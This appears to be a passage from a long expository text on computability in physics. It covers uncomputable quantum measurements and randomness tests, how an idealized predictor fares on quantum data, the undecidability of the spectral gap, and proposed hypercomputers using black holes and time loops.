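The condition on the measurement is necessary because textbook quantum theory counts any assignment of real values to a complete set of perpendicular states as an observable, and so as measurable in principle. *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* (Nielsen, 1997) defines an observable on a system with states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, such as a light field that can contain any number of photons. Its value in state x is 1 if program x halts when given its own number as input, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who could prepare x photons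 and measure this observable would find out whether program x halts. Enough repetitions of an approximate measurement would also work if its error stayed below a fixed level for every x. Nielsen concluded that either the Church–Turing thesis needs revision or nature permits only some of the mathematically allowed measurements, and he conjectured the latter.

If the measurement were possible, the readings for x = 0, 1, 2, … would follow an uncomputable law, even though each probability is 0 or 1, so M's convergence guarantee would not cover them.

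In *Measurability and Computability* (1998), Ozawa objected that a real device has limited precision and works reliably for only finitely many states. One could build a device that counts photons up to some limit and looks up the answer in a finite table. With a high enough limit, the device approximates Nielsen's observable as closely as desired on any finite list of states, so Ozawa calls the observable measurable. But no algorithm can produce the tables for all limits, so the halting function remains uncomputable. Nielsen's definition of measurability requires one device that works for every x, while Ozawa's allows a different device for each finite set of tests. Ozawa's devices pose no problem for M, because a finite table is always computable.

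Nielsen also described a single spin that rotates through the uncomputable angle h from the wave example, but did not consider this case physically interesting because the slightest disturbance would spoil the later digits of the angle. For M, the measurement outcomes are like tosses of another coin with an uncomputable bias, and the excess loss grows only like ½·log₂ n.

### Why almost every record is uncomputable

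As with coin tosses, an infinite record of quantum measurements with two equally likely results is uncomputable with probability 1, because only countably many sequences are computable and each has probability zero. The same holds when one result is more likely than the other, as long as neither is certain.

Landsman (2019) draws a stronger conclusion from the Born rule in *Randomness?*, namely that an endless series of fair quantum coin flips is, with probability 1, algorithmically random. Every finite string therefore appears in it infinitely often and with the frequency expected by chance. But by a theorem of Chaitin's, nobody could prove that a particular record of measurements is algorithmically random.

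Similarly, among finite records of n bits, fewer than one in 2^k can be produced by a program shorter than n − k bits, because there are fewer than 2^(n−k) such programs. The chance that a fair record can be compressed by more than 20 bits is therefore less than one in a million, however long the record.

### What M loses on a tilted spin

An electron's spin gives one of two results, up or down, along any axis. If an experimenter prepares it up along one axis and measures it along another at an angle θ, the probability of "up" is cos²(θ/2). At 60° this is 3/4. A predictor that uses the true law then has an average loss of

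−¾·log₂ ¾ − ¼·log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.811 bits per measurement.

This is the entropy of the result, and no predictor has a lower expected loss. Over a million measurements, the minimum expected loss is about 811,278 bits, and chance typically moves the actual loss about 690 bits above or below that.

M's total loss exceeds the true law's by at most K(μ), the length of a program that contains the angle and the formula. If that program is 200 bits long, M's expected loss is at most 811,478 bits. The extra 200 bits are less than the typical variation in loss between runs of the experiment. M's probabilities converge to 3/4 and 1/4.

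### Arguments that the results are uncomputable with certainty

A statement that holds with probability 1 can still have exceptions. For example, a fair coin could conceivably land heads forever. In 2008, Cristian Calude and Karl Svozil argued that a sequence of quantum measurement outcomes is certain to be uncomputable, not just with probability 1. *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2012) gives a more general proof that does not assume the two possible outcomes are equally likely.

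Both arguments rely on value indefiniteness, the idea that some measurements have no predetermined result. Its main support is a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967. For a system with three distinguishable states, one can picture a measurement as a choice of three perpendicular directions in an abstract space, exactly one of which gets the answer "yes". Kochen and Specker found a finite set of directions that can't all have predetermined answers if each answer must stay the same whichever two other directions the experimenter chooses with it. But their theorem does not identify which directions lack an answer, so it isn't enough to certify any particular device.

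Abbott and colleagues prove, by following the consequences through a couple of dozen linked triples, that two directions more than about 37° apart cannot both have a predetermined "yes". Suppose the system is prepared so that direction a is certain to give "yes", and let b be a direction at 45° to a. Then b can't have a predetermined "yes". Suppose it has a predetermined "no". Let c be the direction at right angles to b in the plane of a and b, and let d be perpendicular to that plane. Since d is at right angles to a, its answer is "no". The directions b, c and d form a triple, so c must be "yes". But c is also at 45° to a, so it can't be "yes". Therefore b has no predetermined answer.

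One proposed random number generator uses a particle with three possible spin values, +1, 0 and −1. It prepares the particle with spin 0 along one axis, then measures the spin along a perpendicular axis. Quantum theory gives +1 and −1 a probability of 1/2 each. Both correspond to states at 45° to the prepared one, so neither outcome is predetermined. The argument still holds if the second axis is misaligned by up to 30°.

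The conclusion that the output is uncomputable requires four assumptions:

- Each measurement has a single, real result. The many-worlds interpretation denies this.
- A predetermined result does not depend on what else the experimenter measures. Bohmian mechanics, in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions, denies this.
- If the system is in a state ψ, a test for ψ has a predetermined "yes".
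- If some program correctly outputs every result in an endless series, then each result was predetermined, even if nobody knows the program.

If the record were computable, the last assumption would make every result predetermined, which contradicts value indefiniteness. The same reasoning shows that no program can output any infinite part of the record, a property called bi-immunity.

The last assumption is doubtful. If a chance process happened to give 0 forever, a very short program would match its record, but only by coincidence. The assumption excludes such coincidences, but the Born rule already gives them probability zero, so the assumption adds little to a result that holds with probability 1.

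Bi-immunity also implies little about M's loss. Suppose a source tosses a fair coin repeatedly and records the first result once, the second twice, the third four times, and so on. With probability 1, no program can output an infinite part of this record, because it would then output infinitely many of the tosses. Yet the first million bits contain only 20 tosses, so M loses about 20 bits plus a constant on them. M loses one bit per measurement on the proposed generator because the Born rule gives the outcomes independent, equal probabilities.

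### Computable models would permit signals

A different argument starts from Bell's theorem. A deterministic program can exceed Bell's bound if it has access to both detector settings. *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (Bendersky, Senno and colleagues, 2016) shows that such a program would also let people send messages by choosing the settings.

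Suppose Alice and Bob work in distant laboratories. In each round, both choose a setting and receive a result, and a program computes the results from the settings and the number of the round. To exceed Bell's bound, at least one person's result must depend on the other's setting in infinitely many rounds. Say it is Bob's. He can't use this dependence until he knows the program, but he can learn it if he and Alice know a limit on its running time:

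1. In some rounds they use settings they agreed on beforehand. Bob goes through a list of all programs that respect the time limit and adopts the first one that reproduces his results so far. After finitely many mistakes, he settles on one that keeps working.
2. In the other rounds, Alice uses a bit of her message as her setting. Bob's program tells him whether he has a setting that would make his result depend on hers. If so, he uses it and reads off her bit.

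The two kinds of round must come in an order that no program within the time limit can predict. Otherwise the boxes could behave differently in the rounds Bob learns from. A slower program can generate such an order in advance.

Bob finds the right program after finitely many rounds, though he can never be sure that he has. If the laboratories are far enough apart, Alice's message then reaches him before light could carry it. The protocol needs the time limit because only an incomputable method such as M can learn every computable function from examples.

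*Non-signaling deterministic models* therefore leaves believers in a computable, deterministic mechanism three options: accept faster-than-light signals, suppose that no usable time limit exists, or deny, as 't Hooft does, that the measurement settings are independent of the mechanism. Bohmian mechanics avoids this choice because its particles start from random positions, so no program computes its measurement outcomes.

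*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion without a time limit, but assumes that the settings are incompressible. In the simplest case, Alice and Bob each have an idealized box, and their results agree except when both settings are 1. If Alice's results were computable, Bob could calculate them, compare them with his own, and work out her setting in every round in which his is 1. If signalling is impossible, her results must therefore be uncomputable. Real particles can't produce these correlations perfectly, but the argument extends to correlations that laboratories can produce. It shows only that uncomputable settings lead to uncomputable results, so it can't rule out a world in which both are computable.

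### Indeterministic or incompressible

Landsman argues that "random" is always defined by its opposite, and that quantum theory involves two opposites, determinism and compressibility. A process is indeterministic if its past does not fix its results. A record is algorithmically random if no program much shorter than the record can produce it. An indeterministic process can produce a compressible record by a fluke, and a deterministic process can produce an incompressible one if its starting point is random.

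Landsman uses this distinction to argue against Bohmian mechanics and 't Hooft's automata, which both reproduce the Born rule by averaging over hidden states. In a real series of measurements, something must determine which hidden state occurs in each run, and a typical sample from the Born probabilities is incompressible. A theory that supplies the sample therefore contains irreducible randomness, while one that doesn't fails to determine the results. Landsman concludes that no truly deterministic theory is strictly compatible with the Born rule.

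Defenders of these theories reply that initial conditions always lie outside a deterministic theory. Landsman answers that this only moves the randomness from the results to the initial conditions. That is a fair criticism of the claim that these theories explain the randomness. But no experiment could check compatibility in Landsman's strict sense, since a computable selection of hidden states could match every frequency anyone has measured. As with the digits of the doubling map, it makes no difference to M whether the randomness enters through the initial conditions or the results.

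### Testing quantum bits

Several groups have looked for signs of uncomputability in data. *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen and colleagues, 2010) compared ten strings of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) bits from each of five sources. Two were quantum devices that send photons at a beam splitter: the commercial generator Quantis and one built by a group in Vienna. The other three were the binary digits of π and the pseudo-random generators of the programs Maple and Mathematica.

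One of the five tests uses the bits to look for evidence that certain numbers are not prime. For any composite number n, at least half of the numbers below n are "witnesses", meaning that a quick calculation with any one of them shows that n is composite. The bits determine which numbers to try. Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that a long enough algorithmically random string always leads to the right verdict, so quantum bits might need fewer attempts. The test used all 246,683 Carmichael numbers below 10^16, which are composite numbers that pass a simpler test for primes. Another test treats each 1 as a step up and each 0 as a step down, and measures the distance between the highest and lowest points of the walk.

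| Source | Amount of the string needed in the primality test (mean score) | Range of the walk (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Maple | 104.9 | 125,300 |
| Mathematica | 113.5 | 96,450 |
| π | 104.7 | 82,120 |
| Quantis | 112.6 | 211,300 |
| Vienna | 103.5 | 152,900 |

The primality scores don't separate the quantum sources from the others. The walks do, but the difference suggests flaws in the quantum devices. An ideal fair coin would have an average range of about 105,000, and a bias of a few parts in 100,000 would be enough to produce the Quantis figure. Several of the Vienna strings also had the wrong frequencies of short patterns. *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (Calude, Dinneen and Dumitrescu, 2009), an extended account of this work, reports that some differences between the computable and quantum sources were statistically significant. But a faulty device can produce a significant difference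 as easily as uncomputability can. Moreover, the Kochen–Specker argument does not apply to beam-splitter devices that use only two distinguishable states.

In *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2018), Abbott, Calude and colleagues tested a superconducting circuit with three states, to which it does apply. They took 80 strings of 2^26 bits (about 67 million) each from this device, from π and from four pseudo-random generators. Short patterns occurred less evenly in the quantum strings because of a known bias in the experiment. Only the last of four tests based on primality found significant differences between the quantum and pseudo-random strings, and Abbott and colleagues could not tell whether uncomputability was the cause. They concluded that the tests showed no strong quantum advantage.

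Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, applied related tests to two other quantum generators, with almost a thousand times the statistical power of an earlier search. They included strings that repeat in a loop and are therefore highly compressible. This is a useful control because a test that can't detect such loops is unlikely to detect subtler kinds of computability.

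Later papers make stronger claims. *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (2023) claims to show "strong incomputability" experimentally with a superconducting three-state system. *Testing the 3D QRNG by Undoing* (2026) bases its claim on theory and acknowledges that standard statistical test suites cannot probe incomputability. The second position is easier to defend because experiments can support the quantum theory behind a device, but the device's finite output can't establish incomputability.

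Every finite string is the beginning of some computable sequence, because a program can store the string, print it, and then print zeros forever. It also begins uncomputable sequences. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) therefore calls incompressibility in the limit unsuitable as a practical criterion for finite data. A particular finite string may still have a short program, but no algorithm can determine this in general. Abbott and colleagues imagine a box that outputs the binary digits of π from the ten-billionth onward. Its output would pass all the standard tests, although a short program generates it.

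*Experiment indicates that Realism, not Locality, is false in Quantum Mechanics* (2025) observes that one can demonstrate that a series is not random but never that it is. If someone found a 1,000-bit program that printed a million quantum results, the fair-coin law would be untenable, because under that law the probability of a record this compressible is less than about 2^−999,000. Failing to find such a program shows much less, as Schmidhuber admitted about his proposed generator.

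### If the outcomes are pseudo-random

Schmidhuber's proposal that a fast pseudo-random generator produces quantum results is thus compatible with the tests so far. Bendersky and colleagues' theorem challenges it, because a fast generator falls within the theorem's time limit. But in a fully computed universe, the experimenters' settings would be pseudo-random too. Landsman notes that if even one experimenter's settings follow a suitably time-limited program, a local model can reproduce the violation of Bell's bound.

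If Schmidhuber were right, M would learn to predict the results of quantum measurements. Suppose that a 1,000-bit program, including the generator's seed, produces all the results of a fair quantum coin, and that a 200-bit program computes the Born rule's probabilities. The Born rule then starts with 2^800 times as much weight in M's mixture as the generator. But the generator predicts every result with certainty, while the Born rule gives each result a probability of 1/2, so every result halves this ratio. After 800 results the two weights are equal, and after 820 the generator has about a million times as much weight as the Born rule. From then on M predicts individual results almost perfectly. Its total loss never exceeds about 1,000 bits, whereas a physicist using the Born rule would have a loss of a million bits on a million results.

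The strings in the 2018 experiment show how much the tests can miss. Python's generator has an internal state of about 20,000 bits, so M's total loss on one of the generator's 67-million-bit strings would be at most about 20,000 bits plus the length of a short program. On an ideal quantum string, the loss would be about 67 million bits. No practical test can search through all possible programs as M does, so physicists could keep using the Born rule without noticing that anything was wrong.

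M would predict better than the Born rule only after roughly as many results as the generator's program has bits. If the seed had 10^43 bits, comparable to the Bekenstein bound for a kilogram of matter, M would give essentially the Born probabilities for as long as anyone could keep observing.

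## A material whose energy gap no algorithm can decide

A finite quantum system with a computable Hamiltonian has computable energies. But physicists often treat a large piece of material as if it were infinite, and in that limit no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a computable Hamiltonian has an energy gap. M only has to predict the next observation, so this undecidability matters for M only if it makes some finite experiment harder to predict.

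### The spectral gap

The ground state of a quantum system is its state of lowest energy, and the spectral gap is the extra energy needed to reach the next state. Suppose a material consists of identical particles on an L × L grid. Each particle has d distinguishable states and interacts only with its neighbours, in the same way everywhere. The material is gapped if its ground state is unique and the gap stays above a fixed positive value as L grows. It is gapless if the energies above the ground state merge into a continuous range. Distant parts of a gapped material are nearly independent. A vanishing gap accompanies phase transitions.

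Several famous open problems are about whether a particular system has a gap. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved that no general method can answer such questions. For each whole number n, they describe a material H(n) whose interactions are given by a few finite matrices with computable entries. If a fixed universal Turing machine halts on the input n, large enough samples of H(n) have a gap of at least 1, in units of the strongest interaction. If the machine runs forever, H(n) is gapless. An algorithm that could tell from the interactions whether H(n) has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

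The theorem also limits what mathematicians can prove about individual materials. Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, mentions an explicit Turing machine with 7,910 states. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, mathematicians cannot use them to prove either that this machine halts or that it runs forever. Choosing n to encode the machine would give a specific material for which they also cannot prove from those axioms whether it has a gap.

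### Building a halting problem into a lattice

A Turing machine changes over time, while a ground state does not. Cubitt and colleagues use an idea of Richard Feynman's to put a whole computation into one state:

(1/√T) · Σ |t⟩|ψₜ⟩, summed over t from 0 to T − 1.

Here |ψₜ⟩ is the machine's configuration after t steps, and |t⟩ is the reading of a clock made from the same chain of particles. The interactions add energy to any state in which successive configurations don't follow the machine's rules, so the state of lowest energy contains the correct history.

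The number n enters through one matrix entry, e^(iπφ), where the binary digits of φ give n. The encoded computation first reads these digits with a quantum algorithm called phase estimation, then runs the universal machine on them.

An energy penalty on the halting configuration makes the ground-state energy depend on whether the machine halts. But for a history of T steps, the penalty raises the energy only by an amount of order 1/T², which shrinks to zero as the chain and its history get longer. The construction therefore needs many copies of the computation, with tapes of every length because nobody knows in advance how much tape the machine will need.

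A tiling that Raphael Robinson published in 1971 supplies them. It uses a set of square tiles with marked edges, and if the marks on neighbouring tiles must match, the tiles can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares of every size that is a power of 4, and squares of each size recur at regular intervals. Cubitt and colleagues turn the matching rules into interactions that add energy for each mismatch, and place a copy of the computation along one edge of every square. If the machine halts, it halts in every square above a certain size, and the number of these squares grows in proportion to the area. For example, if each halting copy adds a billionth of a unit of energy and there is one such copy per million particles, a lattice of 10^15 particles has one extra unit. A mismatched tile could spoil some of the copies, but it affects only those nearby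 and adds more energy than it removes.

The remaining step converts this energy into a gap. Cubitt and colleagues combine the computing layer with a well-known gapless material and add one separate state with energy 0. The possible energies of the whole are then

{0} ∪ {energy of the computing layer + energy of the gapless material} ∪ {other energies, all at least 1}.

If the machine never halts, the lowest energy of the computing layer is just below 0, after a small computable correction. The gapless material's continuous range of energies starts there, so the combined material is gapless. If the machine halts, the computing layer's energy grows without limit as the lattice grows, and this pushes the continuous range upwards. The separate state stays at 0 with no other state below 1, so the combined material has a gap.

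Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial. They give no estimate of d, the number of states per particle, but expect it to be enormous.

### Chains, edges and small disturbances

Matching rules cannot force a non-repeating pattern along a one-dimensional chain, because once a tile recurs, the stretch between its two occurrences can repeat forever. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018) instead uses markers that divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the machine. A copy that runs out of tape raises the energy, while each segment lowers it by a tiny amount that shrinks with the segment's length. If the machine halts, the lowest-energy arrangement has many segments just long enough for it to halt, and the total energy falls without limit as the chain grows. Halting makes the material gapless here, the reverse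 of the two-dimensional case.

The chain's undecidability depends on very fine tuning. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) add a small energy ε to every marker. The bonus for a segment of w particles is at most 2^−(2^w) on the same scale, so even ε = 10^−30 outweighs it for segments of seven or more particles. Computations that need that much tape then have no effect on the gap, and an algorithm can decide whether the gap exists by checking short chains. It is unclear whether a similar change would make the two-dimensional problem decidable. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia don't expect such a simple change to work there, because the two-dimensional construction uses a rigid tiling instead of finely tuned markers.

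These proofs also rely on how the material behaves at its edges. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) define a gap for an infinite material without edges and prove that it is still undecidable whether this gap is zero. They also give an algorithm whose upper bounds converge to the gap, although no algorithm can compute in general how close they are. The gap can thus be approximated from above, just as Ω can be from below. For a magnet whose atoms form a pattern of triangles and hexagons, their algorithm proves that the gap is at most 0.94 times the interaction strength, but it is not known whether there is a gap.

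Other properties are undecidable too. According to Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams* (2019) shows that no algorithm can in general map a material's phases. They also report that imposing symmetry on the interactions does not in general remove the undecidability. Tachikawa proves that no algorithm can decide, for every theory of a certain type, whether its lowest-energy state breaks supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between two classes of particles.

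### A particle and a fluid that compute

Undecidable questions also arise in classical mechanics. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) showed that a single particle moving in a three-dimensional potential (a fixed pattern of forces) can be equivalent to a Turing machine.

Such a system can store the machine's tape in the digits of a position. Let the binary digits of x be the cells to the right of the machine's head, and those of y the cells to its left, nearest first. If x = 0.101 and y = 0.01, moving the head one cell to the right transfers the first digit of x to the front of y, which gives x = 0.01 and y = 0.101. As in the doubling map, this takes only simple arithmetic, namely doubling x, halving y, and adding or subtracting a constant. *Undecidable problems* (2012) states Moore's result for maps of this kind, which apply a different linear rule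 in each of finitely many regions.

If the starting position is a known fraction, a computer can calculate the position after any number of steps of such a map. But no algorithm can decide for every starting position whether it will ever reach the region that represents halting. Moore calls this a stronger kind of unpredictability than chaos, because the question remains undecidable even when the initial state is known exactly.

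*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) raises the objection that a tape of n cells requires a precision of about 2^−n. If the potential is one metre wide and distances below the Planck length have no effect, there is room for only about 116 cells on each side of the head. The machine then has finitely many configurations and must eventually halt or repeat itself, so its long-run behaviour is decidable. The lattice of Cubitt and colleagues avoids this limit because a longer tape takes up more space rather than requiring more precision.

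Moore also asked whether a fluid could compute. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020), Cardona, Miranda and colleagues found a steady flow without viscosity that can simulate any Turing machine. The velocity at each point never changes, but the path of a speck drifting in the fluid performs the computation. The flow fills a three-dimensional sphere, a curved space with specially chosen distances. A version in ordinary space has infinite energy, so *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) calls it non-physical. In *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021), the velocities change over time, and it is undecidable whether the whole flow will ever reach a certain set of states. Wolpert and Korbel report that steady flows with viscosity can also compute.

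The mathematician Terence Tao has suggested that a computing fluid might lead to a blow-up, in which the velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for viscous fluids allow blow-up. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find it very hard to read. If the proof holds up, the equations cannot fully describe a fluid from every starting condition, because an ordinary solution ends at the blow-up. The steady computing flows are unaffected, since they last forever. The equations are also only an approximation for real fluids, which consist of molecules.

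### Growing samples

If each particle has d states, the energy matrix for a sample of H(n) with L × L particles has d^(L²) rows. With ten states per particle, even a 10 × 10 sample has a matrix with 10^100 rows, but a program can still calculate the gap in principle. It can also compare the gap exactly with a number such as 1/2, because every matrix entry is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Rounding therefore isn't the source of uncomputability here, though it can be in a noiseless wave detector.

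If the machine halts, H(n) at first seems gapless as the sample grows, and then at some size a gap of 1 suddenly appears. No computable function of n gives an upper limit on that size, because otherwise one could solve the halting problem by checking samples up to the limit.

*Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2015) describes simpler materials with explicit size thresholds. Up to the threshold, each particle in the ground state has a definite state of its own, like a bit in a computer's memory. In larger samples, the ground state is highly entangled. The gap stays constant up to the threshold, so it can't be used to predict the change.

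| States per particle | Largest L before the change |
|---|---|
| 6 | 15 |
| 7 | 84 |
| 8 | 420 |
| 9 | 3.3 × 10^7 |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10^36534 |

The last two materials encode Turing machines with five and six internal states that run for an exceptionally long time before halting. If the particles are 0.3 nanometres apart, the material with nine states per particle changes when the sample is about a centimetre wide. The one with ten would change only when the sample was far larger than the observable universe.

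Suppose an experimenter goes through every material H(n) and every sample size in a fixed order, and records 1 if the gap exceeds 1/2 and 0 otherwise. No algorithm can decide which materials will eventually change. Yet the record is a computable sequence, because one program can calculate each entry from its sample's matrix. If the program is 10,000 bits long, M's total loss on the infinite record is at most 10,000 bits. M therefore gives the correct entry a probability below one half at most 10,000 times, even though infinitely many materials change.

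M can do this because predicting the result for a sample of size L requires knowing only what happens at that size. The record never contains the answer for an infinite lattice, and a long run of 0s for one material fits either answer. For the same reason, these theorems don't support Faizal and colleagues' argument that undecidability rules out a simulated universe.

M may still fail to predict a change if its data come from only one material. Laws under which nothing ever changes have shorter programs, so M may give them nearly all the weight until the sample reaches the threshold. But the limit on M's total loss doesn't depend on the sample size at which the change occurs.

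### Predictors with a time limit

Prediction is much harder when the predictor must answer within a limited time, which is the situation logical induction addresses. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines predicting a computation as finding its result faster than the computation does. Anyone who understands how H(n) works can skip the enormous matrix and run the encoded Turing machine, which is far quicker. But some computations have no substantial shortcut, and no physical computer could run such a computation for 10^36534 steps.

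Suppose a predictor reads n and, within a computable time limit, either gives a size and predicts that H(n) will have changed by the time it reaches that size, or predicts that it will never change. The predictor must be wrong about infinitely many materials, because if it made only finitely many mistakes, one could correct them with a list and solve the halting problem.

A time-limited predictor could instead forecast one sample at a time and always assign some probability to a change. It then loses little while nothing changes, but several bits at each change it had no time to calculate. Over the experimenter's whole record, these losses can add up without limit, while M's total stays below 10,000 bits.

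A computable predictor cannot match M, however long it takes for each answer, because every mechanical method of inferring rules fails on some computable rule, as Svozil notes.

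## Black holes, time loops and other proposed ways to compute the uncomputable

An experimenter who measures larger and larger samples of the undecidable material never learns the answer for an infinite lattice. A hypercomputer would have to deliver such an answer in finite time. Most proposals for building one aim to solve the halting problem, and each relies on something unlimited, such as speed, running time or precision. If one of them worked, its outputs could follow a law outside M's hypothesis class.

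### Machines that speed up

The simplest proposal is a machine that completes its first step in half a second, its second in a quarter, its third in an eighth, and so on. After one second it has completed infinitely many steps. To solve the halting problem, it simulates the given program and raises a flag if the program halts. After one second, the flag is up if the program halts and down if it never does.

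One objection is that the machine's state after one second is undefined. If it switched a lamp on or off at every step, there would be no last step to settle whether the lamp ends up on. The flag avoids this problem because it moves at most once.

The physical objection is harder to avoid. In quantum theory, a system with average energy E above its ground state needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a perfectly distinguishable state, so halving the time for a step doubles the energy it requires. The 144th step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, and would need about 4 × 10^9 joules. Light travels only about 10^−35 metres in that time, so the energy would have to fit into a space so small that it would collapse into a black hole.

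### An endless computation outside a black hole

General relativity seems to allow an infinite computation at ordinary speed, because clocks on different paths can record different amounts of time. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth, a computer can run forever by its own clock, and light from every point on its path can reach a single event. An observer can reach the same event in a finite time by their own clock. The computer simulates a program and sends the observer a signal if the program halts. If no signal has arrived by that event, the observer concludes that the program runs forever.

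In 2002, Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, worked out such an arrangement for a rotating black hole. Einstein's equations give it two horizons, at

r± = m ± √(m² − a²),

where m is the hole's mass and a its rotation, both expressed as lengths. Nothing that crosses the outer horizon can get back out. For a hole of 10 million solar masses with a = 0.6m, the horizons are at about 27 million and 3 million kilometres. The computer orbits outside, while the observer falls in with a suitable angular momentum and reaches the inner horizon within minutes. By then, signals from the computer's entire infinite future have arrived. Both travel in free fall, so neither has to withstand any acceleration. In a hole without rotation, the observer would hit the central singularity before the later signals could catch up.

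The same device could test whether the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. The computer would derive every theorem in turn and send a signal if it found a contradiction.

A Malament–Hogarth spacetime is never globally hyperbolic. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) explains that determinism therefore fails in the sense that no complete set of data at one time fixes everything that happens later. In the rotating black hole, prediction fails at the inner horizon, which is where the observer needs to interpret the absence of a signal. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) argues that a computing device based on classical physics can surpass Turing machines only in a spacetime of this kind. Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture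 says, in one form, that realistic spacetimes are globally hyperbolic. If that is true, no such device can exist.

### Blueshift and the inner horizon

Signals sent over an infinite time must reach the observer within minutes, so the later ones arrive compressed and with enormously increased energy. A computer that kept transmitting at a constant frequency would deliver infinite energy. Etesi and Németi reply that the computer needs to send only one short signal. The observer might mistake stray radiation for this signal, so they propose sending it in a code agreed in advance. The observer can also work out from the arrival time when the program halted, then rerun the program to check.

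Their reply does not remove the dependence on extreme energies. In the example above, a signal's energy on arrival grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every 25 seconds the computer waits before sending it. A photon of visible light sent after about half an hour would arrive with more than the Planck energy, about 2 × 10^9 joules, at which physicists expect general relativity to need quantum corrections. Longer waves would add only perhaps another quarter of an hour, because waves much longer than the hole's width hardly enter it. The classical theory can therefore be trusted for less than an hour of the computer's infinite working time.

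The black hole also amplifies any small disturbance that falls in, which turns the inner horizon into a singularity. Etesi and Németi cite the physicist Amos Ori's calculations that this singularity is weak. In a million-year-old hole of 10 million solar masses, the singularity would stretch a traveller by less than one part in 10^55. They conclude that the scheme works in classical general relativity, but concede that quantum effects, including black hole evaporation, might stop it from working.

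### What quantum effects leave of the speed-up

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects do defeat it. They begin with empty space, where an observer can gain time by accelerating away and returning, like the travelling twin in the twin paradox. Quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat, an effect named after the physicist William Unruh. If the observer can survive a temperature T, and the journey takes a time τ by the observer's clock, the computer gains at most a factor α with

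ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this allows a factor of about e^(10^14) in one second, if the observer could survive the acceleration. That is more than enough for any practical calculation, but any finite factor is too small for the halting problem, since no computable function limits how long halting programs can run.

They find a similar limit in anti-de Sitter space, a Malament–Hogarth spacetime with a negative cosmological constant. There the computer accelerates outwards forever while the observer waits a finite time. The acceleration exposes the computer to thermal radiation at a constant temperature. Over an infinite time, even a very sturdy computer would almost surely meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it.

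A rotating black hole would have to last forever, but one of 10 million solar masses evaporates in roughly 10^88 years. Surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature would keep it from shrinking, but the radiation would eventually destroy the computer. A conserved charge might instead stop the evaporation. Borsten and Kim rule this out by appealing to the swampland conjectures, which are proposed restrictions on any theory of quantum gravity. They also invoke a proposed "no-transmission principle", according to which anyone who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up. An observer would have to reach that horizon to conclude from silence that the computer never sends a signal, because at any earlier point they could have received signals from only a finite part of the computer's life.

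These arguments are not a complete proof, because they rely on unproven conjectures. For black holes, the bound on the rate of speed-up also holds only as an average over repeated use, but in a single use the computer still has only a finite lifetime, which is enough to rule out hypercomputation.

The computer also needs unlimited memory, because the long-run behaviour of a machine with finitely many states is decidable. The Bekenstein bound limits the number of states a system of a given size and energy can have. Borsten and Kim consider storing extra information in a large number of particle species or in the exact value of a field, and argue that quantum gravity limits both. A computer could still grow into more space, but the accelerating expansion of our universe appears to limit how much space and matter it could ever use.

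### Time loops

Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain closed timelike curves, paths on which a traveller returns to their own past. Such paths can lead to contradictions. For example, if a computer receives a bit from its own future, flips it and sends it back, the bit it sends must be both the same as the bit it received and different from it.

Deutsch proposed in 1991 that nature avoids the contradiction by using probabilities. If D is the probability distribution over what enters the loop, and S is the operation that the computer performs, then D must satisfy the consistency condition

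S(D) = D.

A distribution that satisfies it is called a fixed point. For the flipped bit, the only fixed point gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. With finitely many possible messages, a fixed point always exists.

Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, showed how a loop without a size limit could solve the halting problem. The message in the loop is a transcript of the first t steps of a program P, and the computer applies these rules:

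- If the transcript shows P halting, send it back unchanged and output "halts".
- If the transcript is correct but P has not halted yet, output "runs forever". Toss a coin to decide whether to add one more step or start again with an empty transcript.
- If the transcript contains an error, replace it with an empty one and output "runs forever".

Suppose P halts after 1,000 steps. An unfinished transcript has some chance of eventually growing into the finished one, which never changes. The only distribution that stays the same therefore gives the finished transcript probability 1, and the computer outputs "halts". If P never halts, the only such distribution gives probability 1/2 to the empty transcript, 1/4 to one step, 1/8 to two steps, and so on. The computer then outputs "runs forever" with certainty, although the transcript it reads has only one step on average.

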